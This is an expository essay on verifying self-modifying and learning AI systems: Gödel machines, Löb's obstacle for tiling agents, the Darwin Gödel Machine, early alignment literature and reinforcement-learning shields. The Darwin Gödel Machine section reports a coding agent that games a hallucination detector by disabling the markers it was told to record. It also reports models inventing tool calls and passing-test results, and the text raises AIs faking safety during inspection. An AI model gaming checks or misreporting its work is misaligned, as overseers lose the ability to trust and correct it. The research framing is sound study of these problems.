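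- which inputs count as reward, and what each computation and action costs
- what the designer knows about the environment, which may be no more than a set of possible probability distributions
- the initial contents of the memory, including the machine's own program
- the utility function, along with ordinary logic, arithmetic and probability theory.

Schmidhuber points out that a program can contain a complete description of itself, since programs that print their own text exist.

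The searcher tests short programs that extend a proof through a fixed set of instructions. The instructions can add an axiom, apply an inference rule to two earlier theorems, or record the current contents of part of the memory as a theorem. No instruction can insert an invalid step, so the machine never has to check a finished proof for mistakes.

Each of these short programs gets a share of the running time, and longer ones get less. A program with a share of 1/1,024 that needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof finishes after the searcher has run about two million steps in total. The overhead factor does not grow with the difficulty of the theorem, and Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in that sense. But it can be enormous. With 32 possible instructions, a program of ten instructions gets about one part in 10¹⁵ of the time.

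### The condition for a rewrite

The machine switches only after it has proved what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If the proof arrives too late for t₁, the machine does not switch.

A machine that does not switch will go on searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of every rewrite it might find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. It has found program A, which earns 2 per step but stops searching. Switching always takes 10 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. If the search continues, it will find program B after another 100 steps, and B earns 5 per step. The totals are:

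- switch to A now: 990 × 2 = 1,980
- keep searching, then switch to B: 100 × 1 + 890 × 5 = 4,550
- switch now to a version of A that also keeps searching: 100 × 2 + 880 × 5 = 4,600.

The target theorem is false for A, although A would double the reward. It is true for the version that keeps searching.

According to Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning it has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The whole argument is that if waiting were better, the machine could not have proved the target theorem.

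The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. The machine cannot make even a large improvement unless it can prove the improvement's value. The assumption that its axioms are consistent is also too weak, because consistent axioms can be false. For example, axioms that give a robot's battery life as ten hours when it is five can be consistent, but the robot may use them to prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

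The target theorem also does not guarantee that a rewrite preserves a safety property. If the reward in the planetary example counted only delivered samples, a rewrite that delivered more of them could pass even if it made the middle rover deliver while the lander was transmitting. The designer would have to put the property into the utility function, with a penalty for violations large enough that no gain elsewhere could outweigh it. The machine may even rewrite the utility function, but only after proving that the change is better according to the old one.

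Schmidhuber accepts that some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, and replies that humans could not do much about these either. This reply is not very convincing, because engineers regularly adopt changes on good evidence without proof. He also notes that the machine needn't calculate either utility exactly. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the few steps needed to make the change. It is harder to justify replacing the searcher with one that will make its own rewrites, because the machine must then prove something about the results of proofs that nobody has found yet.

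### Approving a successor that reasons in the same way

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They treat self-modification as building a successor. An agent "tiles" if it would approve a successor much like itself, which would approve another, like identical tiles across a floor. The reference page *Tiling agents* describes the problem as how the first agent can trust that the later ones keep its objective.

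The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ". Write □φ for the same claim expressed inside T, as a statement about T's own proofs. Löb's theorem is:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only for those statements φ that it can prove anyway.

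To see why, suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ. T fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that. So ¬φ contradicts T, and T proves φ.

Suppose an agent A₁ performs an action b only if T ⊢ (b → G), where G is its goal. It considers building a successor A₀ that follows the same rule with the same theory T.

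1. A₁ must prove that whatever A₀ does, G will hold. It does not know what A₀ will do, so it needs a proof that covers every possible action b.
2. A₁ can read A₀'s code, so it can prove that A₀ does b only if T proves b → G. In symbols, if A₀ does b, then □(b → G).
3. To get from there to G, it needs □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those actions b for which it already proves b → G.

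A₁ would therefore have to settle every possible action in advance, which the harmful actions make impossible. Let G be the requirement that the middle rover never delivers while the lander transmits, and let b be the joint action in which the middle rover delivers and the lander transmits. If T could prove step 3 for b, it would also prove that b satisfies G, which is false.

A₁ must refuse to build A₀ on these grounds even if A₀ is safe and every theorem of T is true. Like Gordon's quickest test for response properties, the rule is sound but raises false alarms.

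The obstacle disappears if A₀ has to show its proofs, because A₁ can then prove b → G itself by checking A₀'s finished proof line by line. But an agent usually builds a more capable successor to avoid working through everything the successor will do. The difficulty also remains when memory and time are limited, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

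### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. The theories form a sequence starting with T₀, in which each Tₙ₊₁ contains Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. But each successor can prove less than its predecessor, which would be odd for a self-improving agent, and after a hundred generations the agent uses T₀ and can no longer approve a successor this way.

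Another remedy, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory mentions a whole number κ but leaves its value open, and for every statement φ about κ it has the axiom

□φ(κ) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ − 1)).

Anything the theory proves about κ therefore also holds for κ − 1. Löb's theorem does not apply because the conclusion is about κ − 1 rather than κ. The theory is also true for every finite κ, because the axiom is vacuously true at κ = 0, and if the theory is true at κ = n, then the axiom is true at κ = n + 1.

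An agent can use this theory if it acts only on a proof that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps. It proves directly that its own next step is harmless. Its successor will act only on a proof of κ harmless steps, and the axiom lets the agent conclude from this that the κ − 1 steps after its own will be harmless. With its own step, that makes κ, so the agent can approve a successor that uses exactly the same rule.

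The drawback is that the agent never learns how large κ is. An outside mathematician can substitute any number for κ and conclude that the agents are safe for that long, but the agents cannot draw this conclusion themselves. In the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one reader thought the chain must end once some agent discovered that κ was too small. The reply was that no agent ever discovers anything about κ, so the chain can always continue.

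The agents in that discussion were modest, and an agent that always finds the best strategy remained out of reach. The first agents to tile were satisficers, which accept any action they can prove to be good enough. Meliorizers, which look for a provable improvement on a fallback policy, came next. The Gödel machine is close to a meliorizer, since it compares each rewrite with carrying on as before.

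The method suits invariance properties, which divide naturally into steps. Response properties are harder, and Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox" of 2013 shows why. An agent must eventually press a button but may leave this to its successor. If it could fully trust the successor's proofs, it would conclude that waiting is fine, because the successor will act only on a proof that somebody eventually presses the button. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. Complete trust in one's own proofs would therefore be a mistake even if logic allowed it. Gordon's learning step that let an agent repeat a trigger forever without responding has the same pattern.

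Agents that work with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this in 2013, though he did not prove that such agents tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. The twelve-year gap suggests that avoiding Löb's theorem was only a small part of the problem.

### A checker that learning cannot change

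The self-trust problem never arises for Gordon's checker. The plan it checks is a finite automaton, which produces no proofs, so the checker's answer doesn't depend on proofs the plan will produce later. The checker also doesn't have to prove its own soundness, because Gordon proved it once from outside. Her argument stays valid because learning never changes the checker.

However, the method covers only small finite models. A program that rewrites itself has far too many possible states to list, since even one kilobyte of memory can be in about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

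As a compromise, a designer could install a fixed program that checks proofs in T and allows an action only if it comes with a valid proof. The successor could be arbitrarily good at finding proofs, and no agent would need to prove T sound, because the designer would have accepted T beforehand. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about the tiling research, preferred a similar design, with a "fixed meta level" beneath an otherwise powerful learner, because it might make desirable properties easier to prove. However, the system could never improve its own logic, and the designer would have to prevent it from overwriting or bypassing the checker.

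The Gödel machine does not appear to draw on the earlier work on verifying agents. Schmidhuber's 2006 edition lists 63 references, 22 of them his own or written with colleagues, and none are by Gordon, by Weld and Etzioni, or about model checking. He wrote that there had been little work on self-improving machines outside his own laboratories. By his standard this was fair, since Gordon's agents could change their plans but not their learning algorithm. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's obstacle also comes from mathematical logic. Approving a successor is similar to re-verifying a plan, but the similarity is no evidence that they knew Gordon's papers.

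### The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting program but no longer required a proof before each change. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A tool for running tests, for example, may help one language model and confuse another. In a sense they returned to Schmidhuber's own methods of the 1990s, when his "success-story algorithm" undid any self-modification that had not been followed by faster reward.

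The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of Python code around a language model that never changes. In each iteration, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, and the parent edits its own code to produce a child. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a re-analysis of the published logs, gives the formula for picking parents. An agent with score s and c children has the weight

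σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Among agents without children, one that solves half its tasks therefore gets about ten times the weight of one that solves a fifth. When the starting point is a task that the parent failed, a second language model reads the parent's log, including the results of hidden tests, and proposes a general improvement.

The child then attempts up to 200 programming tasks. It enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Scores influence which agents become parents, but a low score does not block a harmful change as a failed proof would.

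Zhang and colleagues report the following percentages of tasks solved after 80 iterations. In SWE-bench, agents repair real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of smaller tasks in several programming languages.

| Agent and test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved and tested on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
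| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on all of Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The drop from 38.0 to 30.7 suggests that part of the apparent gain came from picking the agent that happened to do best on those 50 tasks. The last two rows are better evidence of real improvement, because the search never used their tasks. One shows a doubling, but the other a gain of only 4.5 points.

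Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that programs better will be better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found a mismatch between these two abilities and proposed judging an agent by its whole line of descendants instead. The original target theorem had included these later effects automatically, because it compared all the consequences of switching with all the consequences of waiting.

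A separate experiment shows what can go wrong when an agent only has to pass a test. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes made up tool calls and their results, such as reports of passing tests that it had never run. Zhang and colleagues had their system try to fix this. The agent's code recorded special markers whenever it really used a tool, and a detector searched the model's own text for these markers, which would show that the model had imitated a tool call. The highest possible score was 2.

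Over 150 iterations, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by honest means, including a step that removed imaginary tool calls from the output. Another, node 114, reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had stopped recording the markers, against its instructions, so the detector found nothing even though the problem remained unsolved. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they saw this kind of cheating more often when they left the code visible.

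Like Gordon's checker, the detector was out of the agents' reach, but it relied on a signal that the agents' own code produced. Gordon's checker reads the plan itself, so any change that a learning step makes to the plan also changes what the checker examines. A language model with Python code around it has no such complete and readable plan.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. They also kept the outer loop, which picks parents and maintains the archive, outside the agents' control. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) groups their system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Gödel Agent, another team's self-rewriting program. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a newer system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. A bad edit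 to that procedure could affect every later edit, and Schmidhuber had required a proof for this situation.

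## 2012 to 2015: what alignment researchers read of the earlier work

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's obstacle came from mathematical logic, but other people around their institute knew Gordon's research. A 2012 paper released by the institute, then called the Singularity Institute, cites three of her publications. In 2014 the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an interview with her.

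### The interview with Spears

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, interviewed Gordon under her later name, Diana Spears. He began with a long quotation from her 2006 chapter and asked what "incremental" re-verification meant. In her new example, agent A must always stay at least M units away from agent B, and a checker has verified A's whole plan. In one small part of the plan, A moves from location 3 to location 4 if the path is clear. A then learns to go to location 6 instead. Spears saw no reason to check the whole plan again when the agent could check just the changed part and whatever depends on it. How much time this saves depends on the plan, because an agent that ends up in a different place may be at a different distance from B at every later step. She also repeated the claim of a half-billion-fold speedup, most of which came from the slowness of the method used for comparison.

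Muehlhauser asked what kind of AI the verified code contained, and whether it ever included a learning algorithm. Spears answered that the checker verifies only the plan, a finite-state automaton, and not the evolutionary algorithm that changes it. Her example of a change was a lander that waits for rover R1 to confirm each transmission. If R1's radio fails, the lander can replace "R1" with "R2" in that condition. According to her results from 2000, even this small change needs a check, because it lets the lander move on in situations where it previously could not.

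Spears named three groups that had built on this research. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center heard her speak around 2000 and, by her account, followed up with a flurry of studies. They replaced temporal logic with properties from control theory, such as stability, and checked a system's inputs and outputs while it was running. At SRI International, John Rushby at first continued with model checking but later also moved towards monitoring. Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California studied teams of people and software agents. It checked safety constraints on plans for agents that see only part of their situation and cannot be sure what their actions will do.

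If she is right, these groups took up her problem more than her methods. She may also have overestimated her influence on some of them. She dated the first paper by Tambe's group on the subject to 2006, but at a 2001 workshop Pynadath and Tambe had already replied to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms, and she had cited that reply in 2003. The closest follow-up she mentioned is a 2005 paper by David Musliner and two colleagues on verifying controllers that software builds as it runs. She said it built on incremental re-verification in particular. Her list also includes research on air traffic, self-adapting software and neural networks in aircraft, but nothing on general AI.

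Spears was less hopeful about formal methods than her papers suggest. She had always found logic-based approaches hard to scale to complex real problems because of the computation they need, and over her career she had come to prefer run-time checks. She recommended the monitoring research of Insup Lee and Oleg Sokolsky. Sokolsky had also published an incremental model checker with Smolka in 1994.

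Spears considered self-repair the most important open topic. Her 2000 paper had left the repair of plans to future research, but she and her colleagues had also been working on self-repair in swarms of robots. They controlled the robots with simulated physical forces, which restored a disturbed formation through small local corrections, though the result was not always the best possible formation. Spears proposed adding a monitor above such a controller to provide strict guarantees for tasks that need them. She thought many tasks did not, but gave keeping an aircraft from stalling as an example of one that did.

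Muehlhauser also asked her whether autonomy would outpace safety. She thought it already had, particularly in commercial products outside transport. She wanted governments to regulate before a disaster, and suggested a safety certificate like the UL mark on electrical goods. She also wanted shut-off mechanisms separate from the autonomous system's own controls and not connected to the internet.

### Which works they cited, and for what

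Yampolskiy and Fox wrote the 2012 paper, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can pursue goals across a very wide range of situations. Later in 2014, the year of the interview, MIRI set out its view of the field in *Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering*. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) listed topics that nearly 7,000 people endorsed by signing an open letter. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, collected many more questions in a longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*.

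These four documents cite the early research as follows:

| Document | Early work | What the citation supports | Use of its method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy and Fox | Gordon's papers of 1998, 2003 and 2006 | Work on AI safety engineering "has already begun" | None |
| | Weld and Etzioni (1994), Pynadath and Tambe (2002), Gordon-Spears (2003) | Asimov's laws have inspired imitations and criticism | None |
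| MIRI, *Groundwork* | Gordon's papers of 2000 and 2006 | Researchers should extend verification to complex, adaptive systems | Names incremental re-verification as a candidate |
| | Weld and Etzioni (1994) | People find it easy to teach each other norms about harm | None |
| | Menzies and Pecheur (2005), a review of verification for AI | Adaptive AI often behaves in unexpected and undesired ways | Recommends the review as an overview |
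| Russell and colleagues | Weld and Etzioni (1994) | Society will reject autonomous agents without credible safety | None |
| | Gordon's chapter of 2006 | "Partial programs" let a designer constrain behaviour | Names partial programs only |
| *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* | The same two works | The same two points, in nearly the same words | As above |

Nobody in these documents applies one of Gordon's theorems or algorithms, and only MIRI mentions re-verification by name.

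Yampolskiy and Fox cite Gordon under three surnames, Gordon, Gordon-Spears and Spears, so a reader might take her for three researchers. They leave out the 2000 paper, which contains the fast checks. They also overstate the connection to her work. They define safety engineering for AI designed from scratch as giving it goals that help humanity and preserving those goals while it improves itself to superintelligence. Gordon's agents could change transitions in a plan, but they could not improve their own learning. Their next sentence is about keeping a dangerous AI in sealed hardware, and Yampolskiy and Fox don't return to her work.

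MIRI's use of Weld and Etzioni is also odd. *Groundwork* attributes to them the norm "don't let humans come to harm", as an example of something simple for people but very hard to program, but the norm is Asimov's law. Weld and Etzioni had listed among their unsolved problems agents that stand by while a person comes to harm. Their planner handled only a much narrower kind of harm so that it could test plans quickly. They would probably have agreed with MIRI that the norm is hard to program.

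"Partial programs" is a strange label for Gordon's research. In a partial program, a designer writes some of the agent's code and leaves gaps for the agent to fill by learning, whereas Gordon's agents could change any transition in their plans as long as the result still had the required properties. Russell had worked on partial programs with David Andre, and the citation lists their 2002 paper alongside Gordon's chapter. If every way of filling the gaps is safe, learning only selects from behaviour that the designer has already proved safe, and Gordon's theorem on deletion uses the same reasoning. But her faster checks are for learning steps that go beyond such a selection.

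Elsewhere in their article, Russell and colleagues hoped for "techniques designed explicitly to handle learning agents and high-level properties". This description fits her methods much better than the phrase about partial programs, but they gave no citation there.

Her chapter may have reached the 2015 documents through either of two people whom Russell and colleagues thank in their acknowledgements. Muehlhauser had quoted the chapter in his interview, and Spears had listed a 2006 talk on adaptive systems in use, by the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich, as a follow-up to the NASA research. This is only a guess, because neither acknowledgement mentions the citation. But very few people may have brought knowledge of her research into the alignment literature, especially as the Singularity Institute had also released Yampolskiy and Fox's paper.

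The longer survey's section on whether an AI would keep its goals when it improves itself is the part closest to re-verification. It covers Löb's theorem and the procrastination paradox but not Gordon's work. None of the survey's 137 references are to Perkins and Barto or to Kretchmar. One is to a 2010 book on neural networks in safety-critical systems, co-edited by Johann Schumann of NASA Ames. Spears had named the same book as evidence that the NASA research continued.

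The survey's successor, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (Mallah, 2017), split the verification of learning components and of recursive self-improvement into separate headings, and put the obstacle from Löb's theorem in a different chapter, on foundations.

### Reasons to doubt that verification would scale

Spears's main worry about formal methods was how much computation they require. MIRI mentioned this too, but most of the doubts in these documents would remain even if computers were infinitely fast.

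*Groundwork* builds up to general AI in stages. Ordinary AI software is already hard to verify. Software that adapts is harder, and here MIRI relies on Menzies and Pecheur. (Pecheur had spoken at Gordon's workshop in 2000.) A rover that must adapt on Mars without anyone steering it is harder still, because it makes irreversible decisions and must almost never fail. With general AI, people will also want to use the system in more and more kinds of environment, so engineers will struggle to build a representative test or specify everything they require. MIRI concludes that such a system "looks particularly difficult to verify", and that researchers should start early because they have no reason to expect the problem to become easy.

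Russell and colleagues explain the difficulty with environments through the form of a verification theorem:

if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

Unlike a designer of ordinary software, who knows the machine it will run on, a robot's designer has only partial knowledge of the robot's surroundings. In Gordon's example, φ includes the assumption that the three machines observe one another correctly. Suppose the middle rover is receiving while the lander is transmitting, but dust obscures the view and the lander thinks the rover is delivering. Under its original plan, the lander then stays in TRANSMITTING instead of moving to RECEIVING. If the far rover delivered in the same step, the machines are now in the state where the middle rover can deliver while the lander transmits. This single misreading has the same effect as the bad learning step,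 but checking the plans again would find nothing wrong because they haven't changed.

Learning theory offers statistical guarantees, but Russell and colleagues note that these mostly cover simple settings and even then need prohibitive amounts of data. A standard textbook bound gives an idea of the amounts. Suppose a learner chooses one of H possible rules, and the rule fits all its examples. To be sure with probability 1 − δ that the rule is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time, it is enough to have

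(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples.

A thousand yes-or-no settings give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules. The formula then gives about 700 million examples for an error rate of one in a million and 99 per cent confidence. The examples must also be independent samples of the conditions in which the agent will later work, and nobody can supply such samples for an open-ended environment.

Even if the model of the environment is perfect, the requirements may be wrong. Russell and colleagues take an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container and cleans up the same dirt again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. MIRI's example is a rule against communicating anything the agent believes to be false, which still allows lies of omission and misleadingly literal answers. No proof can settle whether a requirement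 is the right one, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to compare it with. Gordon's lander with the broken transmitter has the same problem on a small scale, since it still satisfies both properties after samples stop reaching it.

Yampolskiy and Fox set a "grand challenge" of building a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. Errors multiply as a system becomes more complex, and a single bug, whether from a design error or a hardware fault, could void the safety guarantee. They also cite Löb's theorem as a reason an AI may be unable to prove its successor safe.

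MIRI raised a problem absent from Gordon's research. A general AI might have a model of the people inspecting it. If it worked out that passing a safety inspection would help it reach its goal, it could choose actions that make it look safer than it is. Gordon's lander cannot do this, because nothing in its plan refers to the checker.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* considers the possibility that researchers learn how to build superintelligence while formal verification is still too expensive for the leading teams. In that case, improving ordinary software engineering might be more useful, for example by making programming languages report an error when a number gets too large to store.

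### Constraints and clever agents

Yampolskiy and Fox go further than the others in holding that simple constraints on behaviour are worthless against an AI smarter than humans, because it can find a way round them. They argue that the AI must want to cooperate instead. This seems to dismiss the papers they themselves cite as a beginning, since Gordon's properties are constraints on behaviour.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes proposals for society, external constraints on an AI, and designs that make it safe internally. A run-time guard is an external constraint. The agent may still pursue what the guard forbids, and a clever agent might find a harmful action that the guard does not recognise.

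A verified plan is closer to internal safety. The proof covers everything the plan permits, so the plan leaves even a clever agent no forbidden action to choose. The agent can still break the property if the model is wrong about the agent or its surroundings, or if the agent changes something the checker does not examine. A more intelligent agent would probably find more such opportunities. The objection is still serious, but it reduces to the earlier doubts about environments and self-modification.

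### What verification researchers can reply

Verification researchers can answer many of these doubts by proving something narrower. Russell and colleagues, citing a 2013 paper by Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and others, suggest that engineers verify that an agent acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids having to model the real environment. A checker might prove that the lander never transmits while it believes that the middle rover is delivering. Dust could still mislead the lander, but engineers can test its cameras separately. This would also make re-verification easier, because the proof about the lander's decisions still holds if it learns to interpret its camera images differently. Only a change to the decision rules needs a new check.

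Russell and colleagues suggest verifying a large system by proving guarantees about its components and combining them, rather than verifying it as a single block. They cite seL4, an operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues checked mathematically against a formal specification in 2009. An agent that runs on such a kernel can learn without invalidating the kernel's proof, because learning does not change the kernel. The proof rules out crashes and unsafe operations in the kernel, but it does not cover what the agent decides to do.

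Checkers can also help find mistakes in the requirements. Hinchman and colleagues, whom MIRI quotes on Air Force systems, observed in 2012 that model checking can reveal conflicting requirements before anyone writes code. A suitable checker could have shown the rovers' designers that the middle rover can't deliver after the lander's transmitter breaks. Such a check finds only the mistakes that designers think to look for.

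Model checking has an advantage over testing when an agent tries to look safe, because it covers every sequence that the agent's plan permits, including anything the agent would do after the inspection. But it requires a readable plan from the agent, and MIRI worried that AI algorithms would become more opaque. MIRI quoted Klein's view that anything that makes a system easier for people to think about also helps to verify it.

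Spears told Muehlhauser that researchers should study each problem in depth and then choose a suitable method. She expected the range of methods to grow as systems became more complex. Her advice is reasonable for aircraft and rovers but harder to follow for a system whose tasks nobody knows in advance.

The replies are weakest on self-modification. Yampolskiy and Fox want every generation to supply a proof that it and any upgrade are safe. A fixed checker outside the system could examine these proofs, but the system could then never improve the checker. Russell and colleagues left open whether the problem posed by Gödel's theorem can be overcome, and whether other verification methods of similar strength would face similar problems.

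MIRI chose to work on this problem and others like it instead of building on existing verification methods, partly because no established field studied what to require of a general AI and the area looked much less crowded. It still saw some use in those methods. It regarded proofs as especially strong evidence, though never as certainty, and expected its mathematical models to make later systems easier to verify.

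## 2016 to 2019: keeping reinforcement learning within guarantees

The alignment documents of 2012 to 2015 were mostly about systems that nobody could yet build. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, asked what could go wrong with the learning systems of the day. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five research problems about accidents and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot. Two of the problems, safe exploration and robustness to changed conditions, would remain even if the designer had given the robot exactly the right goal.

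A reinforcement learning agent has to try actions with unknown results. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods pick actions at random or assume that untried actions will turn out well, so they do nothing to avoid such mistakes. Engineers often hard-code safeguards against them. They might program a learning helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, overriding its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions). Amodei and colleagues thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them, but not for an agent that runs a power grid.

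Conditions can also change after training. The robot may have learned in a factory to use harsh cleaning materials that would do damage in an office, or it may meet an office pet for the first time and try to wash it with soap. In either case, it may be confident that it is right. Safety checks that rely on a trained component, such as a vision system that judges whether a route is clear, can also fail without warning when conditions differ from those in training, and re-verifying the robot's plan would not reveal the problem.

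Amodei and colleagues considered safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. One existing approach lets an agent explore freely where any mistake is recoverable, as when a quadcopter flies high above the ground. Another allows only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. Amodei and colleagues came closest to re-verification when they noted open questions about how to update a policy safely in small steps in systems that alternate between learning and deployment, but they did not say how anyone would check such an update.

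In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wrote that formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and they thought AI made all three hard to supply. In their 2017 revision, they wrote that verification must either allow for the learner's future changes or happen "incrementally, online as the learning-based system changes". Gordon had worked on this problem for finite plans, but Seshia and colleagues gave no algorithm for it. They suggested translating learned components into simpler models that a verifier can handle, and monitoring the assumptions about the environment while the system runs. Because most of the verification questions are undecidable, they expected many systems to need run-time protection as well, such as the verified backup controller in Simplex.

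They added that nobody yet understood systematically how design-time and run-time checks should work together. *Safe AI* (2022) repeats that sentence almost word for word, which suggests that little had changed, though this is weak evidence.

### Shielding: a game against the environment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a separate component, called a shield, that blocks unsafe actions both while the agent learns and afterwards. Software computes the shield in advance from two finite automata. One expresses the safety property. The other, called an abstraction, is a rough model of the environment that must allow everything the real environment can do but may allow more.

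Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The agent has to learn an energy-efficient schedule without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

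The software computes the shield in three steps:

1. It combines the two automata into a game. In each round, the environment chooses the next observation and the agent replies with an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the property. The tank's game has 602 states.
2. It finds the winning region, which contains the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the states that do not themselves break the property. It then removes any state where some observation leaves the agent with no reply that stays within the set. Each removal can expose other states, so it repeats this until nothing changes.
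3. In every remaining state, it permits exactly those actions that keep the game inside the winning region.

For the tank, the shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and the tank can gain up to 6 litres in that time, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to the limit of 100. The agent also may not close the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve can be opened again. A check covering only the next second would allow both mistakes, and there would then be no way to correct them.

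A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing any unsafe choice. The agent can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield then picks the first safe one.

The designer must also decide what the agent should learn when the shield replaces an action. The designer can penalize the agent for the action it proposed or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Neither choice guarantees that the trained policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training. With the shield in place, the agent can keep learning indefinitely without re-verification, as with Simplex.

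A shield partly meets Gordon's objection to blocking individual actions, because it always leaves the agent a safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation no matter what the agent did next.

### What the shields achieved

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task:

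| Task | What the shield enforced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 or 15 × 9 grid | No collisions; on the smaller grid, no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | Only unshielded agents received negative rewards |
| Simulated car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | The unshielded car still crashed at the end of training; the shielded one never did |
| The video game *Seaquest* | The submarine surfaces before its oxygen runs out, and not without divers while it has enough | No violations, and about the same score |
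| Water tank | No overflow, dry tank or early switching | Both kinds of agent reached the best policy, but the shielded ones got there much sooner |

Each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took about two seconds or less to compute. Shielded agents often learned faster, partly because they could learn from several actions at once when the shield rejected some of their choices. On the larger grid, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones found the shortest route.

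These results show that shields work when they receive the right information. The grid abstractions were exact. In *Seaquest*, the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. A shield on a real submarine would need reliable instruments to measure both.

The shield also only has to work in environments that match the abstraction, so if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won. For example, if a burst pipe drains the tank faster than the abstraction allows, the shield permits every action once it observes this. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that needing an approximate model is the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable whenever the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

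A shield would have prevented the violation in Gordon's rover example. After the lander's bad learning step, the machines can reach a state where the middle rover must deliver while the lander may either transmit or pause. A shield on the lander would allow it only to pause there. But it could not enforce the rovers' response property, because the method handles only safety properties. A designer could turn the response property into a safety property by adding a deadline, such as five steps.

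### Learning among proved actions

A finite automaton is an awkward model of a car, because a car's position and speed vary continuously. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) started instead from proofs about hybrid systems, in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments and the physical state changes continuously in between. They called their method justified speculative control.

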